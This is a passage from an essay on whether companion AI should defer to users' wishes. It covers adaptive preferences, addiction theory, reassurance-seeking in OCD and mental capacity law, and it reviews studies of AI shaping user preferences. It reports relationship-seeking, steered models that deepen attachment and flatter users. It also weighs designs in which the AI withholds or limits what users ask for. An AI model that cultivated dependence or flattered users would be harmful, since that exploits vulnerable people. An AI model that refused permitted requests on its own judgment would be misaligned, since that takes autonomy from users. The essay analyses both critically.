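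Deprivation can also exaggerate a wish. Nussbaum discusses the philosopher Richard Brandt's example of a man who grew up poor, became wealthy and kept eating stale bread to save for his old age. Brandt thought that early deprivation had exaggerated the man's desire for security, and that the desire would shrink once he saw where it came from. Daniel's request for another hour at two in the morning may be closer to this case than to the sour grapes case. If so, even his ranking of *A* over *N* might be unreliable at the margin, where *N* means going to sleep. But Nussbaum's objection to Brandt also applies here. Nobody can call a desire for money or love exaggerated without some view of how much is reasonable, and people who have always had company may set that amount rather low.

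Another objection is that adapting to real limits is often sensible. The philosopher Donald Bruckner has argued that many adaptive preferences are fully rational, and that the good ones can be told from the bad by how the person appraises them. Take a widower of 85 who has outlived his friends and can no longer follow a conversation in a crowded room. He has come to enjoy his garden and his talking speaker. Wanting a busy social life again would make him miserable. If he considers his situation honestly and approves of how he has adapted, it is hard to see what is wrong with his preference.

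But a person's appraisal of their own wishes can also adapt to their circumstances. Colburn discusses the philosopher Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife brought up to be obedient, who dislikes washing the dishes and wishes she did not dislike it. If approving of a wish were enough to make it autonomous, she would become more autonomous by suppressing her reluctance, which seems backwards. Similarly, Daniel may be proud of needing nobody, and his pride may have the same source as his preference. Approval on reflection counts in favour of a wish but does not prove that the wish is sound.

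Some critics object to judging a wish by its origin. A woman who learned to love reading because childhood illness kept her in bed has no reason to think less of books. The critics are right that an origin in misfortune does not make a thing worthless, but it can cast doubt on the person's testimony. Colburn's idea of covert influence suggests a way to check. Someone could say to Daniel, "You want this because you have nobody else here." He might answer that this is obvious and that he'd like to carry on. He would then still have the wish after hearing the explanation, so the influence behind it was not covert. He might not keep his belief that people in this city are shallow if someone explained it the same way. The check is easy and takes nothing away from him, though a proud man may give the same answer whether or not it is true.

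Doctors must respect a competent patient's refusal even when the operation would clearly help her. A wish can therefore have authority even when it is poor evidence of what is good for the person. Daniel's evenings are his own, much as the patient's body is hers, so someone could accept everything above about isolation and still hold that the decision belongs to him.

Nussbaum rejects two extremes. One is to treat all existing preferences as equally good guides to social policy, which would mean leaving the women in an abusive marriage or an unfair job where they are. The other is to treat preferences as irrelevant to what is good, which shows little respect for the people who have them. She thinks respect for persons is itself a reason to give their desires some weight. Sen and Nussbaum were also addressing different questions from the one Daniel's case raises. Sen was asking how to measure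 a standard of living, and Nussbaum how to choose the basic principles of a constitution. Showing that satisfied people may be badly off does not by itself show that anyone may refuse what they ask for.

A simpler doubt also applies to most engagement preferences, including Daniel's. His wish is a request, and it would still be one if he had many friends. If requests in general do not bind the AI, the argument can reach its conclusion without appealing to his isolation. His isolation would matter only for justifying something stronger, overriding the wish *because* of where it came from, and the three steps are not enough to justify that.

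### Who gets the label

People do not apply the idea of adaptive preference evenly. A well-paid programmer who works from home and plays online games every night may have no more friends nearby than Daniel, but few would suggest that his preferences need correcting. An 82-year-old who says she is happy with her talking speaker is much more likely to hear that she has just got used to being alone. Disabled people who say they have good lives often get the same response from people who cannot imagine living as they do. Development agencies have responded the same way to poor women in poor countries, who feature in many of the literature's examples.

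Privilege also shapes preferences. Nussbaum remarks that people used to being pampered may feel unusually discontented once the person who pampered them is gone. Hardly anyone proposes to discount their complaints, which suggests that whether a wish is discounted often depends more on the speaker's status than on how the wish was formed.

The mistake can be serious for older users. Mengqi Shi notes that many are already losing control over other parts of their lives, so a system that takes charge of the conversation at a vulnerable moment may harm them. Shi nevertheless proposes "bounded alignment", in which designers deliberately limit a companion, for instance by making it unavailable at some hours so that users must seek support elsewhere. This is hard to reconcile with Shi's observation that AI is sometimes the only option a person has. If the problem with Daniel's wish is that he had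 too few options, limiting the companion would leave him with even fewer.

Dropping the concept would also be a mistake, because we would then have to conclude that the widows near Calcutta were well. Nussbaum's visit to a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, in India, suggests a better use for it. The women she met there were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme arrived, they apparently did not consider themselves malnourished or their conditions unhealthy. Afterwards they protested to the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor, and they did not want to go back to living as before. The programme worked by showing the women what they lacked, without needing to refuse them anything. Similarly, a suspicion that Daniel's preferences have adapted is a much stronger reason to find out what he lacks and offer it than to deny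 him what he has.

### When the AI helps to form the wish

The AI itself, as well as isolation, may have shaped the user's wish. Two of the studies by Shi and colleagues tested this. Participants chose an AI or a human listener, but the researchers then assigned them one at random, so only some got their choice. Everyone knew which kind of listener they had. They then discussed their emotional experience by text for five minutes. The AI was GPT-4o in one study and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. The human listeners were other participants, who had the same instructions as the AI to be warm and supportive. After exclusions, the analysis included 944 people.

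People rated the AI higher than human listeners only when they had chosen it. Those who wanted a human but got the AI rated it about the same as others rated human listeners, except that they were somewhat more satisfied. An automated analysis found just as much empathy in the AI's replies to them as in its replies to people who had chosen it, so the difference seems to come from how people received the replies.

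Shi and colleagues then asked whom participants would choose the next time something emotional happened. Of those who had talked to an AI, 70.1% chose an AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human stranger. The effect appeared both among people who had first wanted an AI and among those who had first wanted a human.

It is tempting to conclude that five minutes with an AI won people over, but the starting figures point elsewhere. About 68% of the people who got an AI had wanted one in the first place, so 70.1% is barely a change. In the other group about 62% had first wanted an AI, and this fell to 45.5%. Most of the gap therefore came from people who talked to a stranger and became more willing to do so again. (The comparison over time is imperfect, since no group went without a conversation and the wording changed from "another participant" to "a human stranger". That change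 should, if anything, have made the human sound less appealing.)

Participants who talked to a stranger rated the listener as 1.2 points more non-judgemental, on the seven-point scale, than they had expected, although those who had asked for a human also found theirs less supportive than they had hoped. The researchers did not test whether the drop in fear of judgement caused the change in choice, but it is a natural explanation, because the people who first chose the AI differed so much in that fear from those who didn't.

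The fourth study, which used data from Fang and colleagues' month-long ChatGPT trial, gives clearer evidence that AI use itself changes people's preferences. For each kind of topic assigned in the trial, the table shows the percentage of people who would choose an AI or a human to talk to about personal issues, at the start and after 28 days. People could choose both. "Open-ended" means they could talk to ChatGPT about whatever they liked.

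| Assigned topic | AI, day 1 | AI, day 28 | Human, day 1 | Human, day 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6 | 43.2 | 82.6 | 72.3 |
| Open-ended | 24.9 | 34.4 | 80.5 | 75.1 |
| Impersonal | 20.2 | 19.0 | 83.1 | 81.6 |

The groups differed at the start, but the differences in the AI columns remained after the researchers adjusted for this. The fall in choosing a human was significantly larger with personal topics than with impersonal ones, and less certain for the open-ended group. That group is perhaps the most interesting because it resembles ordinary use. Fewer than 10% of its conversations were mainly about emotional support, but its preference for AI still rose by almost ten points.

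Participants whose AI more often validated their feelings, showed affection or expressed empathy were also more likely to choose AI at the end. The researchers did not set how often the AI did this, so people who were already starting to like the AI may have confided in it more and received more sympathy as a result.

These are answers to a questionnaire, and nobody tracked whom the participants actually turned to. Most people in every group would still choose a human. Even so, the trial creates a problem for developers who justify a companion by what users want, because the AI helps to produce the preference it then serves. Nussbaum reports a parallel argument by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein that people's preferences cannot by themselves justify a law that helped to create those preferences. In his preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's book, Richard Holton considers the extreme case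 in which people's desires adapt to anything. Whatever we do would then satisfy them, so the instruction to satisfy their desires would no longer tell us what to do.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that this is normal for AI and its users. They describe preferences as layered, from passing wants through practical goals to a person's identity and values, and as formed partly through interaction with tools and other people. Daniel's wish for company tonight is a passing want, but a companion that warmly agrees with him every evening could help turn it into part of his identity, as "someone who doesn't need people." Kanwal and Tran want developers to pay attention to how a system changes its users' preferences, and to keep that influence open to the user's own reflection and free of manipulation. But a system built to manage how Daniel's wishes develop intervenes more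 in his life than one that just does what he asks. Asking him what he wants wouldn't make the system neutral either, because, as they also point out, the wording of a question affects the answer.

### Learning from experience, or losing sight of people

A preference is not automatically suspect because it came from using something. People who try a new food and like it will want it again, and someone who confides in a friend every week will come to prefer that friend to others. Most participants in the experiments by Shi and colleagues had a real conversation and updated their beliefs in response. Those who talked to an AI afterwards rated its emotional support about a point higher on the seven-point scale. On Elster's account this looks like learning, and he would in any case distinguish it from sour grapes, in which people downgrade something they can't have.

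What they learned was limited, however. Five minutes with an AI, or even a month of short chats, shows how the conversation feels, which is a poor guide to what a year of it does to the rest of someone's life. In the month-long trial, the assigned topic changed whom people wanted to talk to but had no significant effect on their loneliness. A growing preference for the AI was therefore no sign that it was doing them more good. (Wanting something more does not always mean enjoying it more, either.)

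A more serious problem is that people learn only about the options they try. Suppose Daniel expects people to judge him. If he talks to colleagues now and then, he will find out whether he is right. If he talks only to his companion, his opinion of the AI will keep improving with use, while his opinion of people will stay the same even if it is wrong. Each evening with the AI may be a reasonable choice given what he believes, but together the evenings keep him from discovering any mistake. The participants who had first wanted an AI and got a stranger enjoyed the conversation less than those who got the AI they had asked for, but were more willing to choose a human next time. Few of them would have found this out if the experiment had given them what they wanted.

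This gives Daniel's companion less reason to defer to his view that people are not worth the trouble, which rests on little recent experience, and no reason to encourage it. It doesn't undermine his wish to talk to the AI, which rests on long experience of doing so. Shi and colleagues suggest that when users bring an AI their emotional troubles, it could remind them to talk to people as well. But Mengqi Shi cites research in which users felt rejected by such reminders, especially when they had no one but the AI. A reminder would therefore suit someone who has friends but has stopped calling them better than it would suit Daniel, who would first need to find someone to call.

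## Dependence, addiction and wanting more

Mira has tried several times to spend fewer evenings with her companion AI, and each time she has gone back. These attempts already cast doubt on her wish to keep using it as much as she does, whereas anyone who wants to discount Daniel's wishes has to argue about how they formed. People might use "attached", "dependent" and "addicted" interchangeably to describe Mira, but each word implies something different about how much say she should have.

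### Reliance, attachment, dependence and addiction

Reliance means regularly turning to the AI for comfort or help with one's moods. The test is whether someone opens the app when upset. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) does not treat reliance as a problem in itself.

People are attached to someone or something if they seek it out for safety when upset and are distressed when it is gone. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* points out that AI companions also make people want to look after them, which most other objects of attachment do not. One user in the study by Nguyen and colleagues told an AI partner she felt guilty for not making more time for it. Someone like her may go back partly because she thinks the AI needs her.

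A person is emotionally dependent on an AI, rather than just fond of it, when they rely on it to cope and are either distressed without it or unable to cut down. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) develops a questionnaire on emotional bonds with AI, which includes the statement that the AI "plays an indispensable role in my emotional life". A contented user could agree with that, so failed attempts to cut down are a better sign of dependence.

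Addiction requires more than emotional dependence. An addicted person keeps using something despite serious harm, usually after trying to stop. Mira is emotionally dependent on the companion. She may also be addicted if she has lost sleep, friends and a job over it and still goes back, but not if she has lost only some evenings of television.

Nguyen and colleagues looked for signs of overreliance, meaning reliance that has become compulsive, exclusive or a threat to the user's autonomy. They read 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, and found at least one sign in 63.2% of them and evidence of harm in 10.5%. The first figure is less alarming than it seems, because the most common sign, present in 58 of the 72 conversations that had any, was treating the AI as a companion with experiences of its own, as when one user asked a character about its "life as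 a spy". Claims of exclusivity appeared in five conversations and compulsive return in one. The researchers also counted dependency as a harm, so their finding that overreliance often accompanies harm is partly true by definition.

Chat logs are a poor place to look for failed attempts to cut down, because someone who decides to stop may never tell the AI. When Nguyen and colleagues tested whether language models could detect the signs automatically, the models did well on most of them, including exclusivity, but missed all six instances of either compulsive return or users saying they had no need to talk to others. Six instances are too few for a fair test. Still, a developer trying to identify users like Mira from their messages would probably detect her request for a promise much more easily than her failure to stay away.

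### Why dependence on an AI might be worse than dependence on a person

A man who has been married for 40 years may rely on his wife for comfort every day and be miserable when she is away, but he would be baffled if someone suggested he rely on her less. Neither the strength of dependence nor distress at absence, therefore, can be what makes it objectionable. Nguyen and colleagues decline to set a limit by intensity, because they would then have to decide how much emotional support from an AI is too much. Exclusivity is not enough to make dependence objectionable either, since many good marriages are exclusive, though few leave a person with nobody else to talk to.

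The AI does not depend on Mira in return, whereas a friend who relied on her as much as she relied on him would have his own reasons to keep the friendship healthy. But people also depend on nurses, novels and prayer without being needed back, and they often benefit. A company can also change or withdraw the companion overnight, and some users have grieved when that happened, though a spouse can leave too. The company's power makes the dependence risky, which is a good reason to constrain the company but a weaker reason to refuse what Mira asks.

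A better reason for concern is that a person may remain attached after the relationship has stopped doing her much good, or when she wants to be less attached. This happens between people too, and friends worry about someone who cannot leave a loveless relationship. We should judge relationships with AI by the same standard. In their paper on socioaffective alignment, Kirk and colleagues describe the underlying problem as balancing immediate well-being against long-term autonomy and human relationships. Mira's dependence is objectionable if it defeats her own efforts to change, or if it does her more harm than good. Experiments are needed to find out whether AI companions are especially likely to cause either problem.

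### Wanting and liking

The psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge have argued since 1993 that people with an addiction often keep going back to something they do not enjoy. They distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from "wanting", a pull towards it that cues such as the sight of a glass or a syringe can set off. They put "wanting" in quotation marks because this pull need not be a conscious desire. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of the drug or another for salt water. They said both buttons were worthless, but pressed the one for cocaine more often.

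*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes the early evidence, which came from rats. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes, much as babies do. Berridge and others destroyed almost all of the dopamine in the reward areas of some rats' brains. These rats never ate of their own accord, but they licked their lips as usual when someone put a sweet solution in their mouths. So they still liked sugar although they no longer sought it. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food more without liking it more.

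According to the theory, repeated use of a drug makes this system react more strongly to cues for the drug in vulnerable people, while the pleasure they get from it stays the same or falls. The change can last for years, which would explain why people relapse long after withdrawal symptoms have passed. Evidence in humans comes from drugs for Parkinson's disease that stimulate dopamine receptors. Up to 45% of patients who take them develop strong new urges, in some cases to gamble, shop or binge on food.

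Robinson and Berridge developed the theory to explain drug addiction, though they now think it also applies to some people who gamble or eat compulsively, whose brains react similarly to gambling or food cues. If it applied to AI companions, Mira might feel a sharp pull whenever her phone lit up, even after a week of dull conversations, and satisfying that pull would bring her little benefit. But a companion can be habit-forming without any such change in the brain, so the theory needs to be tested on people who use companions before anyone uses it to explain her behaviour.

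### The trial of relationship-seeking AI

The experiment by Kirk and colleagues is the most direct test so far of whether wanting and liking diverge in people who use AI for company. A relationship-seeking AI acts to build a bond, for example by joking, showing feelings, sharing things about itself or expressing investment in the user. The researchers wanted to set the strength of this behaviour precisely and to prevent participants from changing it through conversation.

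They used a steering vector. A language model passes text through many layers, and each layer represents it as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers trained one further list of numbers, *v*, on nearly 16,000 examples that paired a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. They then added a multiple of *v* to the activations *h* at a single layer while the model was running:

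*h*′ = *h* + λ*v*

A λ of +1 made the model very warm, −1 made it cold and formal, and 0 left its manner unchanged. When simulated users asked for a different manner partway through a conversation, models given only a written instruction to be warm or cold changed a lot, while the steered model barely changed.

The main trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults, who talked to the AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of five values of λ (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1), either emotional and personal topics or UK policy topics, and an AI with or without memory of earlier conversations. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey roughly a month later.

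After every conversation, participants rated the AI on scales from 0 to 100. In the first session, people with a relationship-seeking model rated it 11 points more engaging than people with a relationship-avoiding model rated theirs. By the twentieth session the gap had narrowed to four points, as ratings fell for the relationship-seeking models and rose for the relationship-avoiding ones. People did not find the relationship-seeking models more helpful at any stage.

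Signs of attachment, however, grew over the month. Each Friday, participants rated how much they agreed that they felt sad their conversations were over for the week, a measure called separation distress. Ratings averaged 6.04 points higher with the relationship-seeking models. They rose in every group, and faster with those models, even though participants felt less and less understood by the AI. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the AI. People who had used a relationship-seeking model also rated themselves 5.83 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future. A single session had no such effect a month later.

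The researchers also measured behaviour. At the end, participants could stop at once or spend unpaid extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% said goodbye. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after one session. On average, participants did not say goodbye to the warm models more often than to the cold ones, partly because many also said goodbye to the coldest model.

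Relationship-seeking models improved people's mood after a conversation, but this effect shrank over the weeks. By the end of the month, the models had made no detectable difference to emotional health (depression, anxiety and general well-being) or social health (loneliness and social contact). People who discussed emotional topics finished with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy. A comparison with the single-session group suggests that the policy debates helped a little and the emotional conversations had no effect, but the researchers had not randomly assigned people to that group.

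They then estimated whether each participant's liking and separation distress had risen or fallen over the month, using separation distress as their measure of wanting.

| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| Separation distress rose | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| Separation distress fell | 13.8% | 18.1% |

The 23.0% who were sadder to part from an AI they liked less are the ones the researchers describe as showing signals of dependency. To express how much the AI's behaviour contributed, they used the "number needed to harm", a figure from epidemiology. It is the number of people who have to encounter a risk for one more of them to suffer the harm:

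number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with exposure − risk without)

Relationship-seeking models led to about one extra person with this pattern for every 23 users, compared with relationship-avoiding models, an increase of about four percentage points. A second comparison, which is closer to real companionship, was between people who discussed emotional topics with a relationship-seeking model and people who discussed politics with a relationship-avoiding one. The difference there was about one extra person for every 11, or nine percentage points.

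The reported odds ratios imply that about 21% of people with a cold model showed the pattern, compared with about 25% of those with a warm one, so most of the 23.0% would probably have shown it with either model. The "harm" is also only a pattern in the ratings. The researchers sorted people by whether each of their two ratings trended up or down, so someone whose liking fell very slightly and whose sadness rose very slightly counts the same as someone in real trouble.

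The measure of wanting is also a problem. Robinson and Berridge distinguish "wanting" from distress at going without, which they regard as a rival explanation of addiction. Sadness on a Friday is much closer to that distress. The increased intention to seek AI companionship is closer to ordinary wanting, but it is a considered answer to a survey question, not a pull that people feel when their phone buzzes. Robinson and Berridge's theory also doesn't require liking to fall. They cite a study of drinkers in which those who developed an alcohol disorder over ten years came to want alcohol more and liked it as much as ever. Such people would be in the table's top left-hand cell or close to its border. The researchers call that cell "aligned engagement" and do not count it as a sign of dependency.

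The study also has more familiar limits. An effect of six points on a 100-point scale is small, and most of the results are self-reported. The participants came from the general population and were paid to take part, so they had no reason to try to cut down, and the study could not test whether they would fail. The model was Llama 3.1 70B, which is much less capable than current models. Steering it towards relationships also made it more inclined to flatter and agree, so some of the apparent effect of warmth may come from agreement.

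The study used an old model, but one result makes its findings more relevant to current products. The response was strongest at a λ of 0.5, while at a λ of 1, people found the AI off-putting and became less attached to it. When the researchers scored 100 models from 2023 to 2025 on the same scale, the median 2025 model scored about 0.28, and scores were rising. Developers may be unintentionally approaching the level of warmth that makes people most attached.

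The trial gives developers a good reason not to make an AI try to win its users' affection by default. It is a much weaker reason to refuse Mira in particular, because it provides little evidence about people who already depend on a companion and none about what happens when the companion starts refusing them.

### What theories of addiction imply for Mira

Suppose Mira does want her companion more than she enjoys it. Some philosophers would say that what matters is whether she endorses the wanting. Harry Frankfurt imagined an unwilling addict who hates his addiction. Rostbøll explains that this man wants the drug but does not want to want it. Frankfurt contrasted him with a willing addict, who is glad to want the drug. According to Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory*, if the willing addict's desire faded, he would do whatever was necessary to get it back.

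A companion that helps Mira stay away is helping her resist a desire she rejects if she is unwilling, but this justification doesn't apply if she is willing. She may be both, since she could wish she spent fewer hours with the companion and still wholeheartedly want to be its only one. In that case, her failed attempts to cut down are no reason to refuse her request for the promise.

Pugh's *Addiction, Desire, and The Polluted Environment* reports a lecture in which the philosopher Richard Holton argued that there is little reason to assume an addict's strongest higher-order desire is to stop. Repeated use may also strengthen a lasting disposition to want the drug. Mira's approval of her attachment could then be another product of the attachment, much as Daniel's pride in needing nobody could come from his isolation. But Holton also finds it hard to see why anyone should care about satisfying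 a desire that brings no pleasure and no longer matches what the person believes is worthwhile.

**Disease accounts.** On one view, addiction is a brain disease that takes away control, so the addict needs treatment. Mira's requests would then be symptoms and carry little authority. This view most favours overriding her, but in its strong form it fits the facts badly. In *Addiction Between Compulsion and Choice*, Holton and Berridge (2014) discuss William James's story of a drinker who said he would cross the path of a firing cannon to reach a keg of rum. They reply that real addicts would go round or wait for a lull, and that smokers on aeroplanes wait until they land. Even if Mira did have a disease, refusing her requests would not necessarily treat it.

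**Choice accounts.** Others regard addictive behaviour as ordinary choice, though often a bad one. The psychologist Gene Heyman points to population surveys in which most addicts have stopped by their mid-thirties, often with little help. He argues that most of those who remain addicted have other psychiatric illnesses. Airline pilots and anaesthetists who face random drug tests and could lose their jobs are very good at quitting. On Heyman's account, people go wrong by considering only the choice in front of them. One more evening with the companion does Mira almost no harm, and she may never add up the evenings. A tool that showed her the total and let her set a limit would respect her choices better than a refusal.

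But addiction is more than that. Holton and Berridge note that people who have been through withdrawal are much more likely to take up the drug than people who never used it, often because something reminds them of it. If addiction were only what was described above, they should be the least likely to start again, because they know how bad addiction is and how hard it was to stop.

Pickard (2026), in *What Would You Do Alone in a Cage with Nothing but Cocaine*, asks why people keep using drugs when the harm is severe and obvious. Part of her answer is that some people come to see being an addict as who they are, and people can value an identity even when it hurts them. She describes an informal study by the psychologist Robert West of long-term smokers who had quit that week. Half of them already called themselves ex-smokers, and half of that group were still not smoking six months later.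 Everyone who still identified as a smoker had started smoking again. Those who saw themselves as ex-smokers may have been more likely to succeed anyway, though larger studies have also linked a non-addict identity with staying off the drug.

This bears on Mira because she is asking for an identity, that of being somebody's only one. If that matters more to her than the conversations do, refusing the promise would take it away without replacing it. The title of Pickard's book refers to experiments in which caged rats had nothing but cocaine. In follow-up studies, rats with alternatives or company behaved differently, according to the Society of Addiction Psychology's *What would you do alone in a cage with nothing but cocaine* (2026). The rest of Mira's life may therefore matter more than anything the companion says.

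**Strong ordinary desires.** The philosophers Bennett Foddy and Julian Savulescu go furthest in defending the addict's standing, holding that addictive desires are just strong ordinary appetites. *The Fiction of Affliction in Addiction* (Savulescu 2010) argues that addicts may well be imprudent and have poor self-control, but that these are features of the human condition, not diseases. On this view, Mira's wish deserves the same respect as anyone else's strong wish, including the wishes of people who overeat or love unwisely.

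*Pleasure and Addiction* replies that a person's repeated failure to quit is evidence against her autonomy, whatever she is trying to quit and whether or not anyone disapproves of it. The question is whether her motives still respond to her values. Foddy and Savulescu object that people constantly make choices they know they will regret, and nobody concludes that they lack autonomy. They are right about occasional regretted choices, but years of sincere, failed attempts to quit seem different. How far this applies to Mira depends on how often and how hard she has tried.

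Holton and Berridge propose a middle position, which seems to me the most plausible of these accounts. On their view, addictive desires are very hard to resist but not impossible. Unlike most desires, they lead to action without being weighed against others, unless something checks them. Robinson and Berridge add that someone may resist such an urge many times, yet a single failure can be enough for a relapse. Mira has many chances to give in because her companion is always in her pocket.

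Much of this debate is about blame. University of Leeds' *Excusing addiction* argues that addiction can excuse people simply because the desires are so strong. But nobody is blaming Mira, and excusing what she did last night does not settle whether the companion should do what she asks tonight. The middle path implies that if she asks on a calm Sunday morning for a limit of half an hour a day, then asks on Tuesday night for an exception, the companion has good reason to favour the Sunday request. Both wishes are hers, but she made the earlier one when the pull was weaker. If she has not asked for a limit, the case for imposing one is much weaker, even if she has plainly failed to cut down.

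### Whether "addiction" is the right word

Some of the problems researchers have reported do resemble addiction. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work that describes withdrawal, tolerance and relapse among chatbot users, along with disrupted sleep and schoolwork. Calling people addicted, rather than "heavy users", also takes them seriously when they say they cannot stop.

The case against describing companion users in general as addicted is stronger. Larger doses of a drug typically deepen dependence, but the warmest model in the trial by Kirk and colleagues put people off. The trial also found no benefit, whereas addiction would involve serious harm, and the researchers think the problem may be better described as the displacement of healthier activities. Heavy users in other studies were lonelier, but nobody has shown that their use caused the loneliness. Even among people who try heroin,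 only 25–40% become addicted, according to figures cited by Robinson and Berridge, so a term for the worst cases does not suit everyone who is exposed.

Apparent signs of addiction to an AI companion may also just be affection. Pickard (2024) notes that people usually think of drug cravings as irresistible but don't think the desire for companionship compels anyone. Missing a person, thinking about them at work and going back after a quarrel are seen as signs of love, while similar behaviour towards cocaine is seen as a sign of addiction. It isn't obvious which comparison suits an AI companion, and someone who calls attachment to one an "addiction" has assumed the comparison with drugs without arguing for it.

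The label can also harm the person. Many people find "addict" stigmatising, and once Mira has the label, others may dismiss whatever she says about her companion as a symptom. It also directs attention to her brain and away from a product that may make money from her attachment. "Emotional dependence" is accurate for her and leaves open what caused it. "Addiction" is better kept for someone who keeps using a companion despite serious harm and repeated attempts to stop.

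### Repeated reassurance

Someone who asks for reassurance usually wants relief, not pleasure or company. Clinicians know much more about reassurance-seeking than about attachment to AI. In obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), an intrusive doubt causes intense anxiety, and the person does something to reduce it. For example, a man who drives over a bump may fear he has hit a pedestrian, go back to check and then ask his wife whether he could have hurt anyone. Cognitive behavioural therapists regard both the checking and the asking as compulsions.

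They believe that it keeps the disorder going because, when the wife says no, his anxiety falls, which makes him more likely to ask the next time. He never finds out that the anxiety would have passed without an answer, or that he could have borne not knowing. Her answering may even suggest to him that the question was serious. Soon he thinks of a detail he forgot to mention, and asks again. This account closely fits the forum user in *Reassurance Robots* who was left worse off by a chatbot's answers.

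The evidence for limiting reassurance in OCD is good but indirect. Families who give more reassurance and help more with rituals tend to have relatives with more severe OCD, but severe symptoms also lead families to help more. Exposure and response prevention, in which patients face what they fear without performing the compulsion, is among the best-supported treatments for OCD. However, trials test the whole treatment, and giving up reassurance is only one part of it.

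A trial led by the psychologist Eli Lebowitz at Yale, published in 2020, comes closer to isolating the effect. Researchers randomly assigned 124 children with anxiety disorders to two groups. In one, the children had cognitive behavioural therapy. In the other, only the parents saw a therapist, who taught them to stop accommodating the anxiety, such as by repeatedly answering the same worried question, and to express sympathy and confidence that the child could cope. The two groups of children improved about equally. Because the parents also learned to be supportive, the trial cannot show that holding back would have worked alone.

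Ordinary reassurance is not harmful. Someone who asks once whether a mole looks dangerous needs information, and if the mole changes she should ask again. Reassurance becomes a problem when a person already has the answer and keeps asking to feel certain. A chatbot will struggle to notice this if it does not remember earlier conversations. Chatbots can also make the problem worse more easily than a person could, because they do not tire of the question and can answer it at any hour in fresh words, which lets the user feel that she has learned something new.

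Before asking a family to stop answering, therapists usually explain the cycle to the patient and get his agreement. Together they might list the situations in which he asks, from easiest to hardest, and start with an easy one. He might wait ten minutes before asking, then an hour, or ask fewer questions each day. The family agrees on a reply that acknowledges his distress without answering, such as "I can see you're frightened, but we all decided not to go over this again." If his wife then declines to answer, she is following a request he made when he was calmer.

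A companion AI could play the wife's part for a user who had made such an arrangement, ideally with a therapist. Without one it would have to guess. If it took a frightened person's first question for a compulsion and withheld the answer, it would have the therapist's technique without the explanation and the consent that go with it. (People with dementia who ask again because they have forgotten the answer are in a different position, since the treatment relies on the patient learning from what happens.)

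Mira's wish for a promise may be partly of this kind. If she asks once, she wants a commitment, but if she asks every night, feels secure for an hour and then begins to doubt the promise again, she is seeking reassurance, and repeating the promise may well prolong her doubt. The companion could raise this with her on an evening when she has not asked, and ask whether she would like it to answer differently.

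## Dementia and the wishes of an earlier and a present self

Ruth asks her care device whether her husband is coming because she has forgotten both that she asked and that he died, so the treatment for compulsive reassurance-seeking would not help her. Unlike Daniel and Mira, she had opinions while she was well about how she wanted to grow old, and some of them conflict with what she wants now. Anyone responsible for her needs to know what she can still decide for herself and, where she can't, which of her wishes to follow.

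### What Ruth can still decide

A diagnosis of dementia does not take away a person's right to make decisions. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires others to presume that an adult has capacity unless someone establishes otherwise. She lacks capacity for a decision if an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain leaves her unable to understand, retain or weigh the relevant information, or to communicate a choice. She has to retain the information only long enough to decide, so a decision she made at lunch may still be valid even if she has forgotten it by teatime. Making a choice that other people think unwise does not by itself show that she lacks capacity.

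According to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes*, the test of capacity concerns a particular matter at a particular time, so a person can lack capacity for one matter and have it for another. Ruth may well be able to decide whether to see her neighbour this afternoon, which takes little more than knowing who is at the door and what a visit is like. Deciding whether the device may send recordings of her conversations to its manufacturer is harder, because she would have to keep in mind who might hear them and what those people might do with them. She might be able to make that decision in the morning but not at dusk, when many people with dementia become more confused.

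The impairment requirement also means that the Act does not apply to Daniel. Isolation may have shaped what he wants, but it is not a disturbance of the mind or brain.

When Ruth lacks capacity, whoever decides for her must act in her best interests. They have to consider her past and present wishes and feelings, her beliefs and values, and the views of people close to her. The Act doesn't rank past and present wishes, except that a valid advance decision to refuse a medical treatment binds her doctors as though she were refusing now. A talking speaker is not a medical treatment, so her remark years ago that she never wanted a machine for company isn't binding. The decision-maker must still consider it, and should give it more weight if she wrote it down.

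Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with everyone else. The committee that monitors the treaty said in its guidance, General Comment No. 1, that governments had generally misunderstood what this requires. It wants them to move from substitute decision-making, in which someone else decides for the person, to supported decision-making, in which someone helps the person decide. For example, if Ruth has dementia and is clearest after breakfast, her niece might show her photographs of the people who could visit, explain the choice in short sentences and ask again at that time. If it is still impossible to tell what Ruth wants, the committee would rely on the "best interpretation of their will and preference" instead of her best interests, as UN News (2014) reported.

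Suppose everyone agrees that Ruth wants the device but would be better off without it. Someone applying the Act could take it away after giving her wishes due weight. The committee's standard would allow this only if they could argue that Ruth herself would want it removed. The United Kingdom has ratified the Convention, but its courts apply the Act.

The committee's standard doesn't specify which wishes to interpret. The psychiatrist George Szmukler has suggested reading "will" as a person's deep and fairly stable commitments and "preferences" as what she says she wants at the moment, and in dementia the two can differ. Skowron, a legal scholar at York, warns against treating the "best" interpretation as simply the true one. If Ruth's commitments and her present wishes conflict, there may be several honest interpretations of what she wants, and someone has to choose between them for reasons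 beyond accuracy.

### Dworkin, Dresser and Jaworska

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the best-known case for the earlier self in *Life's Dominion* (1993). He discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who spent her days contentedly with mystery novels, peanut-butter sandwiches and a picture she painted over and over. He imagined that, years earlier, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness she got after developing dementia. Dworkin thought her doctors should respect it, even though that meant letting a happy woman die.

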